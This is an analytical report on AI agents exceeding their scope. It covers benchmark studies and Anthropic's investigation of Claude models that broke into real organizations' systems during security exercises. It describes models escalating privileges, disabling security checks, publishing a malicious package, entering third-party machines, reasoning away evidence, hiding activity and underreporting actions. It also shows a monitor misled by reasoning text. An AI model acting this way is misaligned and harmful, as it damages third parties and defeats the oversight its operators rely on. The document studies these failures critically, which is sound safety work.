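When the instruction named the target, 31.4% of the runs in which the agent acted were overscope, and an unclear target can't explain those. At the vaguest level, where the target was no longer named, the figure was 87.0%, which is 55.6 points higher. Assuming that an agent that goes too far with a named target would also do so with a vague one, about 36% of the overscope at the vaguest level (31.4 / 87.0) would have happened even if the instruction had named the target.

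This calculation has a flaw, because the runs in which agents acted differ between the two levels. Agents acted in 70.9% of runs with a named target and 59.5% with the vaguest one. Runs in which an agent stopped to ask drop out, which leaves a larger share from the less cautious systems. Using all runs avoids the problem:

- Named target: 0.709 × 0.314 = 22.3% of all runs were overscope.
- Vaguest target: 0.595 × 0.870 = 51.8% of all runs were overscope.

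On this basis, about 43% of the overscope would have happened anyway. The corresponding rates for wrong targets are 6.8% and 44.7%, so only about 15% of those errors would have happened anyway. An unclear target therefore accounts for most wrong-target errors but only a little over half of the overscope.

The agent is only partly responsible for the remaining overscope. Instructions that named the target could still be unclear in other ways, because these runs covered all four levels of intent and both levels of reach. The environment also contributed. Overscope ranged from 14.4% to 37.6% on tasks that changed a single bounded object, such as a build setting. It was 59.8% on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure tasks, though there were only three families of infrastructure tasks. In these last two groups, the agent has to work through a shared control, such as a routing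 rule, that also affects things the user didn't mention. The shared storage volume at PocketOS posed a similar risk.

The experiment shows that vague wording causes unwanted actions, but it does not show that the person who wrote the instruction is to blame. Many of these failures happened only because the instruction was vague and the agent guessed. Given the same prompts, Haiku in Claude Code asked a question in 44.5% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%, so asking was possible. This comparison is close to a substitution test, and DeepSeek-v4 does badly on it.

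The overscope that remains when the instruction names its target does not measure misalignment either, because the scoring program records what changed but not what the agent believed.

### The objection that only one action counts as correct

The test is arguably unfair when the instruction is vague, because the correct action stays the same even when the instruction no longer identifies it. An agent that acts on a defensible reading can therefore still be marked as choosing the wrong target. An agent that picked at random from four equally plausible objects would be wrong 75% of the time, almost exactly the 75.1% rate at the vaguest level. That rate therefore depends partly on how many plausible objects the designers put in the environment.

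Ji and colleagues concede that an agent may sometimes choose a defensible alternative, and that people could disagree about the narrowest proper scope of a few tasks. They based each boundary on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, which makes the boundaries realistic, but some other readings may still be reasonable.

The objection is right that the scores count actions the designers assumed the user did not want, rather than actions a reasonable agent would have avoided. But the objection doesn't justify most of the guessing. When several objects fit the instruction and the action is hard to undo, the defensible response is to ask, and UnderSpecBench doesn't count a question as an overstep. The objection is also much weaker when the instruction names the target, so it doesn't invalidate most of the 31.4%.

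### When the limits are unclear or missing

UnderSpecBench used small or inexpensive models, and newer ones might do better. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses. It used seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version stated everything, and the other six made the goal, the context or the limits either ambiguous or missing. Each model ran every version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

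| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

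Agents that didn't know the goal often failed to finish but rarely broke a rule, while agents that didn't know the limits finished about as often as before but broke the rules without knowing it. A user who checks only whether the work is done would miss the broken rules.

The objection about a single correct answer is hardest to meet in the last row, because the scoring still applies limits that the researchers removed from the task. In one scheduling task, the full version prohibits access to certain material, and the version with missing limits omits that prohibition. An agent given the second version has a good defence if it uses a tool supplied for the job, but a much weaker one if it opens a file of passwords, because most people would expect an agent to leave passwords alone without being told. Both actions get the same score, so the 95.3% of runs that broke an unstated limit is not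 a rate of misconduct.

The first row is more useful for judging agents. When the task stated its limits, agents broke them in only 1.3% of runs. UnderSpecBench's rate was much higher, at 31.4%, but its tasks and models were different, and it named only the target without listing everything the agent had to leave alone.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of telling an agent what the user has consented to. Each of its 76 scenarios has two versions that differ only in a short passage stating this. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and an old settings file with the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the settings file.

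| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with the consent passage | Overreach without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The researchers chose these 76 scenarios by hand, and the effect was much smaller in a set of 500 scenarios that also varied the phrasing, the files and the distractions. In that set, removing the consent passage raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 points. Results on the 76 scenarios also varied between versions of the experiment. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the passage was 6.6% in one version and 21.1% in another.

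The harness made a larger difference than the wording. In the 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. This caution did not obviously reduce task completion. OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks across the models tested, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code, though the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out. Some of the measured overreach may be false alarms. A person who checked 50 runs judged about a quarter of those flagged by the scoring rules to be acceptable, all of them in one type of scenario.

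In both experiments, agents mostly kept to limits that someone had written down. This result is more likely if agents try to follow instructions and carry on where the instructions don't cover a case than if they disregard what users want, at least on tasks like these. But Qu and colleagues caution that an agent given an explicit list of permissions can just match its actions to the list. Such a test doesn't show whether the agent can work out the limits for itself, which ordinary users expect it to do.

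### How often agents ask

The harness also affects how often an agent asks for clarification. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of its UnderSpecBench runs in the Codex harness but in only 10.5% of those in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by giving the model a tool for it. Haiku asked often in both of its harnesses.

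Agents asked questions steadily more often as the target became vaguer, but vague intent had a less regular effect. As intent went from clearest to vaguest, the share of runs in which Haiku in Claude Code asked a question went from 30.2% to 33.9%, 63.1% and then 49.6%. Ji and colleagues argue that this is because a missing target suggests an obvious question ("Which of these two?"), whereas a very vague request leaves the agent unsure what to ask. Greater potential damage raised the same system's rate only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

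The newer models in Huang and colleagues' experiment did not ask questions more often. Averaged over the six unclear versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the fully stated task. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0.0% to 3.2% when the limits were missing. Agents seldom ask about a restriction that nobody has mentioned, so answering their questions would do little to prevent this kind of overreach.

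An agent that asks often may still have poor judgement if many of its questions are unnecessary. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore measured both how often an agent asked about vague instructions and how often it correctly judged whether an instruction needed a question. The agent trained in the paper asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and judged 83.95% of all the instructions correctly. Other methods that asked at similar rates sometimes differed considerably in accuracy. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to tell well-specified coding tasks from underspecified ones, although their results improved by up to 74% when they could interact with the user.

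In *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) used a separate agent to spot missing information, and the combined system asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones. ProvenanceGuard, by She et al., also separates spotting missing information from doing the task, and was tested with 11 models. These results suggest that developers can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask without replacing the model that does the work.

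In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking questions helps on larger jobs. They built 100 tasks from real commissions on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and gave agents an incomplete request for each one. A simulated client answered the agent's questions before work began, and the agent then had to finish without further answers. Two of the models also did the tasks under two other conditions, one with no questions allowed and one with the complete requirements supplied at the start.

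| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna failed 94 tasks when it worked without asking questions. It completed 69 more tasks when it had the full requirements, so missing information accounts for 69 of those failures. Asking questions recovered 43 of the 69. The other 25 of the 94 tasks failed even with full requirements, so clearer instructions from the client would not have prevented those failures.

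Stronger models did better when allowed to ask questions, with GPT-6 Astra completing 67% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 63%. But every agent was instructed to clarify critical details, so the results measure how well the models use questions, not how readily they ask them unprompted. The results also provide a rare measure of misunderstanding. Even after the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents later described it wrongly in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases, depending on the model, so an agent can act on a wrong reading despite a clear explanation.

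### Clear requests that run into an error

Agents also go too far when the request is simple and something in the environment breaks. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents ordinary jobs, such as summarizing a file, and then removed the file, denied permission to read it or made a website return an error. They tested four harnesses with eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20. In 1,244 of 1,920 runs with an error (64.8%), the agent did something the researchers rated medium or high risk, such as searching through unrelated files, turning off security checks or emailing strangers to ask for the missing data. The agents disclosed only about half of these actions in their final reports.

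In one run, an agent lacked permission to read a file. It searched the computer, found a log showing that it could give itself administrator rights, and used them to print out all the system's settings. The printout contained the value the user had asked for, along with the researchers' own OpenAI access key. The user got the answer they wanted, but nobody had agreed to expose the key.

The 64.8% does not estimate how often this happens in normal use, because all these runs contained an error and the researchers had given the agents wide access and an email tool. A language model assigned the risk ratings, though it agreed with human experts on 89.2% of the severity labels in a sample. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason did not make such behaviour less common. Five of the 13 kinds of risky behaviour became more frequent as OpenAI's models became more capable.

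These requests were clear about the goal, but like almost all requests, they didn't say what to do if something went wrong. Most users would expect an agent to look for a missing file in the next folder as part of summarizing it, but no reasonable reading of "summarize this file" permits emailing a stranger. The PocketOS deletion also began with an error during a routine task. A more precise description of the task would not necessarily have prevented that deletion, but an instruction to stop and report any error might have.

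## Anthropic's four intrusions and the test of changing the transcript

Investigators can use the same method on a real incident by editing its transcript and running the agent again from the edited point. Anthropic did this in 2026 after Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The people who set up the exercises had made a mistake, the instructions had a gap, and the models had passed over signs that something was wrong, so all three usual explanations had some support.

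In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. In all four cases, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. No prompt specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person intervened.

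| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Cut off its own target by accident, tried to give up, then entered a third party's machine | It used up its text allowance |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name, and copied and altered user records | The company's server stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
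| Internal research model | Lost its target to an automatic shutdown, then entered an unrelated company's system | It recognized a real company and stopped |

The false statement about the internet resembles the wrong label in variant B of the database example, because the models' own principals had misinformed them. The missing scope made the task underspecified. But the models also came across a lot of evidence that the systems were real, much as the agent in variant D came across a note.

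### Three accounts in six weeks

When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, it knew of three cases and described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. But it already thought Mythos 5 had gone to unacceptable lengths, and it acknowledged that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognizing a real system.

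A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed weak operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed the fourth case and withdrew its July interpretation. It attributed the models' behaviour to two forms of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

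In its July account, Anthropic relied heavily on what the models wrote while they worked. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the company took this to be what the model believed. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had read the reasoning more closely, rerun edited transcripts and examined the models' internal activity.

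Part of the change, though, is in how Anthropic uses the word "misalignment". In July, the company had seen no model pursuing a goal of its own, and in September it still found no goals beyond the assigned task. Under the narrow definition in its March post on auto mode, these models would count as overeager rather than misaligned. The new evidence is about how the models handled warnings, and it would be equally important under either term.

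### How the test works

The method, called resampling, starts like the substitution test, with a transcript cut shortly before the harmful action. But the investigator keeps the same model and changes one thing in the transcript, such as a tool's output, the user's instruction or a sentence in the model's reasoning. The investigator then runs the model many times with the change and many times without it, and compares how often it takes the action. If the test covers several turns, a second model simulates the computer systems.

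What a difference means depends on what the investigator edited.

| Edit | The action becomes rarer | The action stays as common |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the instruction | The gap in the instruction was a cause | The gap made little difference |
| Make the facts clearer | A false belief was a cause | The belief was not what kept the model going |

Both rows can come out positive for the same incident, because an action can depend on a gap and a false belief together.

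### Mythos 5 explains the evidence away

The Mythos 5 case worries Anthropic most. Early in the run, the model noted that publishing its package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, although that was the correct year.

To find out whether the evidence was unclear, the investigators showed each tool output from the run individually to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs pointed to a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted only three outputs, about 1%, that way. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

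This comparison is slightly unfair to the model in the run. The copies were answering a direct question and had not read a prompt saying there was no internet access. The model had been given that assurance, so it should have needed more convincing. But its doubts should have grown as contrary evidence accumulated, and instead they shrank. The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged this in up to about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero by the time it published the package. An honest misreading would be easier to believe if Mythos 5 had started out mistaken and then failed to notice the evidence, but it was aware of the danger at the start.

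In the next experiment, the investigators added signs of a live system, such as genuine-looking certificate information, to what the model saw. Adding them just before the model committed to the plan raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Adding them earlier, when the model was only exploring, made no clear difference to its actions either; it would write that the system looked real and carry on.

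The only change that worked was a line of output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line, none of the reruns continued along the original route, but in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. Stopping is partly to the model's credit, since an agent with no concern for outsiders would have gone ahead. But the model needed proof before it stopped, whereas even a bank must hold back a suspicious payment on reasonable grounds. Searching for a simulated target is also not very safe for a model that had originally mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

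### A reminder that wore off

The investigators also edited the instruction by adding a user message that limited the scope to the systems and accounts named in the task and told the model to leave everything else alone.

| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Three model turns before the action | 40% |
| Two turns before | 45% |
| One turn before | 55% |
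| Immediately before | 90% |

The missing scope statement was a cause under the general test. A single message stopped nearly all the reruns when it was the last thing the model read. This result supports part of the July account.

Anthropic attributes the decline to momentum, meaning that a few turns of the model's own activity can override an order. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The rates are all multiples of five, as they would be with 20 reruns at each position. If there were 20, the difference between 55% and 40% could easily be chance, but the drop from 90% to 40% probably isn't.

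The experiment doesn't show how well a proper prompt would have worked. The turns between the reminder and the action presumably came from the original recording, which had no reminder. A model rerun from that point would see that it had already disobeyed the user three times, and it disobeyed again 60% of the time. A scope statement at the start of the real run would have been hundreds of turns back, which might have weakened its effect. But a model that had read it might never have left the exercise.

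Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to state the scope in every prompt and to phrase limits as instructions. If someone has misconfigured the network, the description "You do not have internet access" misleads the model, while the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 wrote that the website was real and that the data belonged to real users. When the investigators paused the transcript and asked, it said the company was real in 89% of answers and that it had authorization in 75%. It usually explained the authorization by saying that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organizers.

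So the investigators tested reality and permission separately.

| What they added | Reruns that acted against the company's system | Reruns that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 20.8% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% | 16.7% |
| A banner on the system forbidding access | 23% | 2.1% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Signs that the model lacked permission had a large effect, but more proof that the company existed had almost none, because the model already treated the company as real. Opus 4.7 changed its actions in response to cues about its situation, whereas Mythos 5 had mostly changed what it wrote.

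This makes an honest misreading more plausible for Opus 4.7, but the model inferred permission from poor evidence, namely a similar name and its ability to reach the site. Network access does not grant permission, and neither did the token the PocketOS agent found. In reruns of the key moments, the model raised the question of ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

When the investigators then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it did not. But the second question strongly suggests that answer. The model's response to the banner is better evidence, because it turned back when nobody was questioning it.

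### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three it had then examined, recognized that its target was a real company and ended its attack unprompted. The reruns, which started from the moment of recognition, removed most of that reassurance because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them.

The model may still have been likely to stop eventually. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945^10, or about 43%. If the stretches were not independent, a model that had found a reason to continue after the first warning might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, the original log recorded an unusual outcome, which people who read only that log had assumed was typical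 of the model.

The model did investigate, spending about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) working out whether the internet was real, but it reached the wrong conclusion, and did so again in 75% of reruns. Separate copies judged 66% of the same evidence to be real, compared with 31% for the model in the run. That gap is smaller than Mythos 5's, though the comparison covers only the period when this model was actively considering the question.

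One edit to the instructions counts strongly in the model's favour. The investigators told it that if the environment had failed, it could end the task without penalty by using a command and giving a valid reason. With that change, the model gave up in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone. It gave up within ten turns in 40% of reruns that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real. Nobody had told the original model what to do if the exercise broke, and that omission seems to have mattered at least as much as the missing scope.

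The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software made the command fail. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the model continued because it could not abort. The failed command explains why the session continued, but not why the model entered someone else's machine and read a person's private information, since an agent that can't end a session can still take no further action. Anthropic has examined this case less thoroughly and is less concerned about it, mainly because of those attempts to quit.

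### Why a cause is not an excuse

Suppose a driver doing 90 miles an hour in fog hits a parked car. In clear weather the driver would have seen the car and braked, so the fog was a cause of the crash. The driver is still at fault, because a careful driver would have slowed down. Similarly, if an agent no longer takes a harmful action when given a clearer instruction, the unclear instruction was a cause, but a careful agent with the same unclear instruction might have stopped or asked.

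The substitution test evaluates an agent by keeping the poor instruction unchanged and replacing the agent. Anthropic ran a version of it by having nine Claude models take over the transcripts just before the harmful steps, for a single turn each. The table shows roughly how often three of them did not proceed.

| Transcript | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
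| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

On its own transcript, Mythos 5 held back less often than any of the other eight models. They had the same prompt, with its false statement about the internet and its missing scope, so the prompt can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. On the internal model's transcript, the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, but Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 almost never did, so that situation evidently misled more than one model.

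All nine substitute models come from one developer and may share the same faults. Each also continued another model's work for only one turn, so the rates don't predict how often these models would have reached the same position on their own.

### Can an investigator believe the reasoning?

A model's reasoning text can mislead software as well as people. Anthropic tested a monitor that checks transcripts after the event for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model had not written in its reasoning about the harm it had done. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would therefore help the monitor catch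 some incidents but make it miss others.

Asking the model questions also has problems. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of those it was told were private. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

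The investigators also examined the model's internal activity with two tools. One turns the activity into a written description, and the other measures how closely it resembles the pattern that usually comes before a given word. The first tool found a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's text called it simulated. Its descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence. Some describe the model as "building a justification", which may mean only that it was writing an argument.

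Even so, Anthropic says it trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This is a little surprising, since the company had just retracted a conclusion drawn from reasoning text, though the newer methods are indeed harder to interpret. A sensible rule is to give more weight to statements that conflict with what the model later did. Mythos 5's early remark that a real upload would be wrong is better evidence of what it understood than its many later assurances that nothing was real.

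Nobody found evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was being dishonest. Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment requires a system to cause harm knowingly, so that definition would leave the case unresolved. Recklessness describes the case better, since a person can be reckless about a risk without being sure that the harm will happen.

### What training may have contributed

Anthropic didn't find a single root cause in Mythos 5's training, but it found a decision it regrets. It had trained two versions of the model. The first version's training included some early exercises in respecting boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second version's training left these out and penalized the model for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version, which became Mythos 5, much more usable.

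The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against about 4.1 for the released model. The company doesn't say what effect the penalty on questions had, and because it made both changes at the same time, nobody can separate their effects from that decision alone. But a developer that discourages questions and then gives the model an impossible task with no stated limits has some responsibility for what the model guesses.

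The models had also been trained in settings where most things were fake. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by noting, correctly, that the website or application was simulated. This habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell simulated systems from real ones. The behaviour became less common during training, so Anthropic doubts that training consistently rewarded it.

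### Trying to make it happen again

Four incidents are too few to measure a tendency, so Anthropic built two simulated versions. In the first, a misconfigured capture-the-flag task has no solution within its stated scope. In the second, the model has an ordinary coding job that it can't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment. The table shows how often each model did something severely harmful in the first and tried to cross the boundary in the second.

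| Model | Severe harm, capture the flag | Boundary crossing, coding jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasizes the fall from roughly 80% for Mythos 5 to roughly 30% for its newest models, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly better than the newest models in the same test. Progress is clearer in the coding jobs. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most likely to attempt an escape in those jobs, although its own figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

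None of these percentages estimates behaviour in normal use. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear authorization. A deeper problem is that in every harmful run, the model had correctly said that the situation was fake in some way. In the real incidents, the model was wrong to call the internet a simulation, and investigators could hold that error against it. In a replication, the same conclusion may be a sound inference from clumsy details, such as messages from supposed humans that were written by a language model and read that way. The replications can show that a model is willing to act once it thinks nothing is real, but they can't show whether it would too easily mistake a real situation for a fake one.

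Anthropic lists related weaknesses in the resampling experiments. Edited text and invented tool responses never quite match the original environment. A rerun that starts partway through also inherits whatever the model had already done wrong, and may continue it. Language models graded most of the results, and people could not check them all. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate. By that standard, the fall from 69% to 23% when Opus 4.7 saw a banner is more reliable than either number.

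### The British case and the outside reviews

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case at the UK's AI Security Institute, with the important difference that the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs in July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. In the worst of those nine, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

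The instructions were at fault here too. Nobody had told the agents not to approach outsiders, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to think the task had no solution within its scope. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. Comparing these runs is only a rough version of the clarity test, because AISI didn't assign prompts at random or report how many of the ten runs were of each kind.

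When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic found no concealment in its own four cases. Hiding the evidence shows that the agent expected someone to object, but it might have thought that person was a character in an exercise. AISI says its analysis of what the agent believed gives "a mixed picture". Anthropic has promised its own alignment assessment of those transcripts, and AISI said it intended to have METR review the case.

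Outside commentators mostly drew conclusions about security. In July, Willison (2026), in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, called such testing "a spectacularly risky business" and urged laboratories to watch their test environments closely. The security specialists in Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, also thought the main lesson was about controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the September assessment, which puts far more blame on the models than the July report did, but still stated that "The cause was not a model deciding to break out." That is true of how the models reached the internet, which was open to them, but it leaves out what they did there. An annotator who relied on it would probably record only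 an operator error.

METR agreed in September to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It has access to transcripts from outside the periods in question and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. According to The Decoder, METR's proposal for such investigations also includes checking whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the cause. Anthropic only partly answers that question in its assessment.

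A separate METR document is easy to confuse with that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. The review therefore does not independently confirm what the edited transcripts showed.

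## Turning field reports into an alignment rate

An alignment rate is the share of a stated set of agent runs, sessions or opportunities that contain no misaligned action. The usual method is to divide the number of sessions with a misaligned action by the total number of sessions and subtract the result from 100%. Field reports supply neither number directly, because they cover only events that someone noticed and chose to report.

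If each session is one opportunity, the number of misaligned cases on record is roughly:

recorded cases = opportunities × true rate × share detected × share reported × share classified correctly

Suppose users notice half of all misaligned actions and report a fifth of those they notice, and coders correctly label 72% of the reported ones. Only 7.2% of misaligned actions are then recorded as misaligned, so dividing recorded cases by sessions gives a rate about 14 times too low. Coders also mistake some honest misreadings for misalignment, which raises the measured rate by an amount that is just as hard to know.

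### The choice of denominator

Anthropic's two searches for intrusions by Claude models show how much the rate depends on the denominator. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had found six runs with intrusions, in three incidents, among 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By September, it had found seven runs, in four incidents, and had searched roughly 481 million transcripts.

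| Count | Denominator | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,006 evaluation runs with possible internet access | 43 |
| 3 incidents | The same 141,006 runs | 21 |
| 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 0.015 |
| 7 runs | The 9.2 million of those transcripts that Claude reviewed | 0.8 |

The rate of intrusions across everything Anthropic had searched fell by a factor of almost 3,000 in six weeks, even though the company had found one more intrusion. The September search deliberately included evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, the environments in which models practise tasks during training, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. In many of these, Claude presumably could not reach any outside system, so including them increased the denominator without adding any chance of an intrusion. The units also differ,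 because one run can produce several transcripts if each subagent has its own log.

Neither rate describes ordinary use. All seven runs were misconfigured hacking exercises without the safeguards in customers' versions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. That may be right, but these searches can't confirm it because the transcript types Anthropic lists don't include customers' sessions.

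The most informative denominator would be the number of runs in which the internet was open by mistake and the model could not reach its intended target, but Anthropic has not published it. If 2,000 of the 141,006 runs met both conditions, the six in which models broke into real systems would give a rate of 0.3%, and if only 200 did, the rate would be 3%. Four of the six runs attacked the same company in the same exercise, so they are closer to one repeated event than to four separate ones.

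The numerator depends on how serious an event has to be to count. The September search turned up no other case of similar or worse severity. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but a count of all unintended actions would include them. Researchers have no agreed cut-off. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses.

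Counts become very large when the cut-off is low enough. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, including failed attempts and some from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Mills also cites a rate of 1.5% for attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 to escape a sandbox, a closed test environment. That rate comes from experiments in which escaping was the only way to finish the task, so multiplying it by the hundreds of thousands of test runs the companies conduct would be a mistake.

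A rate can also look small because its unit is small. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate of getting around restrictions at less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single model response, and GitHub Copilot sessions average nearly 60 model calls. At 60 completions per session, 0.01% of completions could affect up to 0.6% of sessions.

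### What a search can miss

Anthropic's July search used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR. One of the missed transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone uncounted because nobody had reviewed the transcript, not because someone had misjudged it. The omission made both the numerator and the denominator (141,006) of the July rate too small.

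The September search first flagged the roughly 2% of transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The designers of the September search also knew what those four looked like. Because they built it to look for intrusions, it provides little evidence about other kinds of misalignment, such as an agent lying about its test results.

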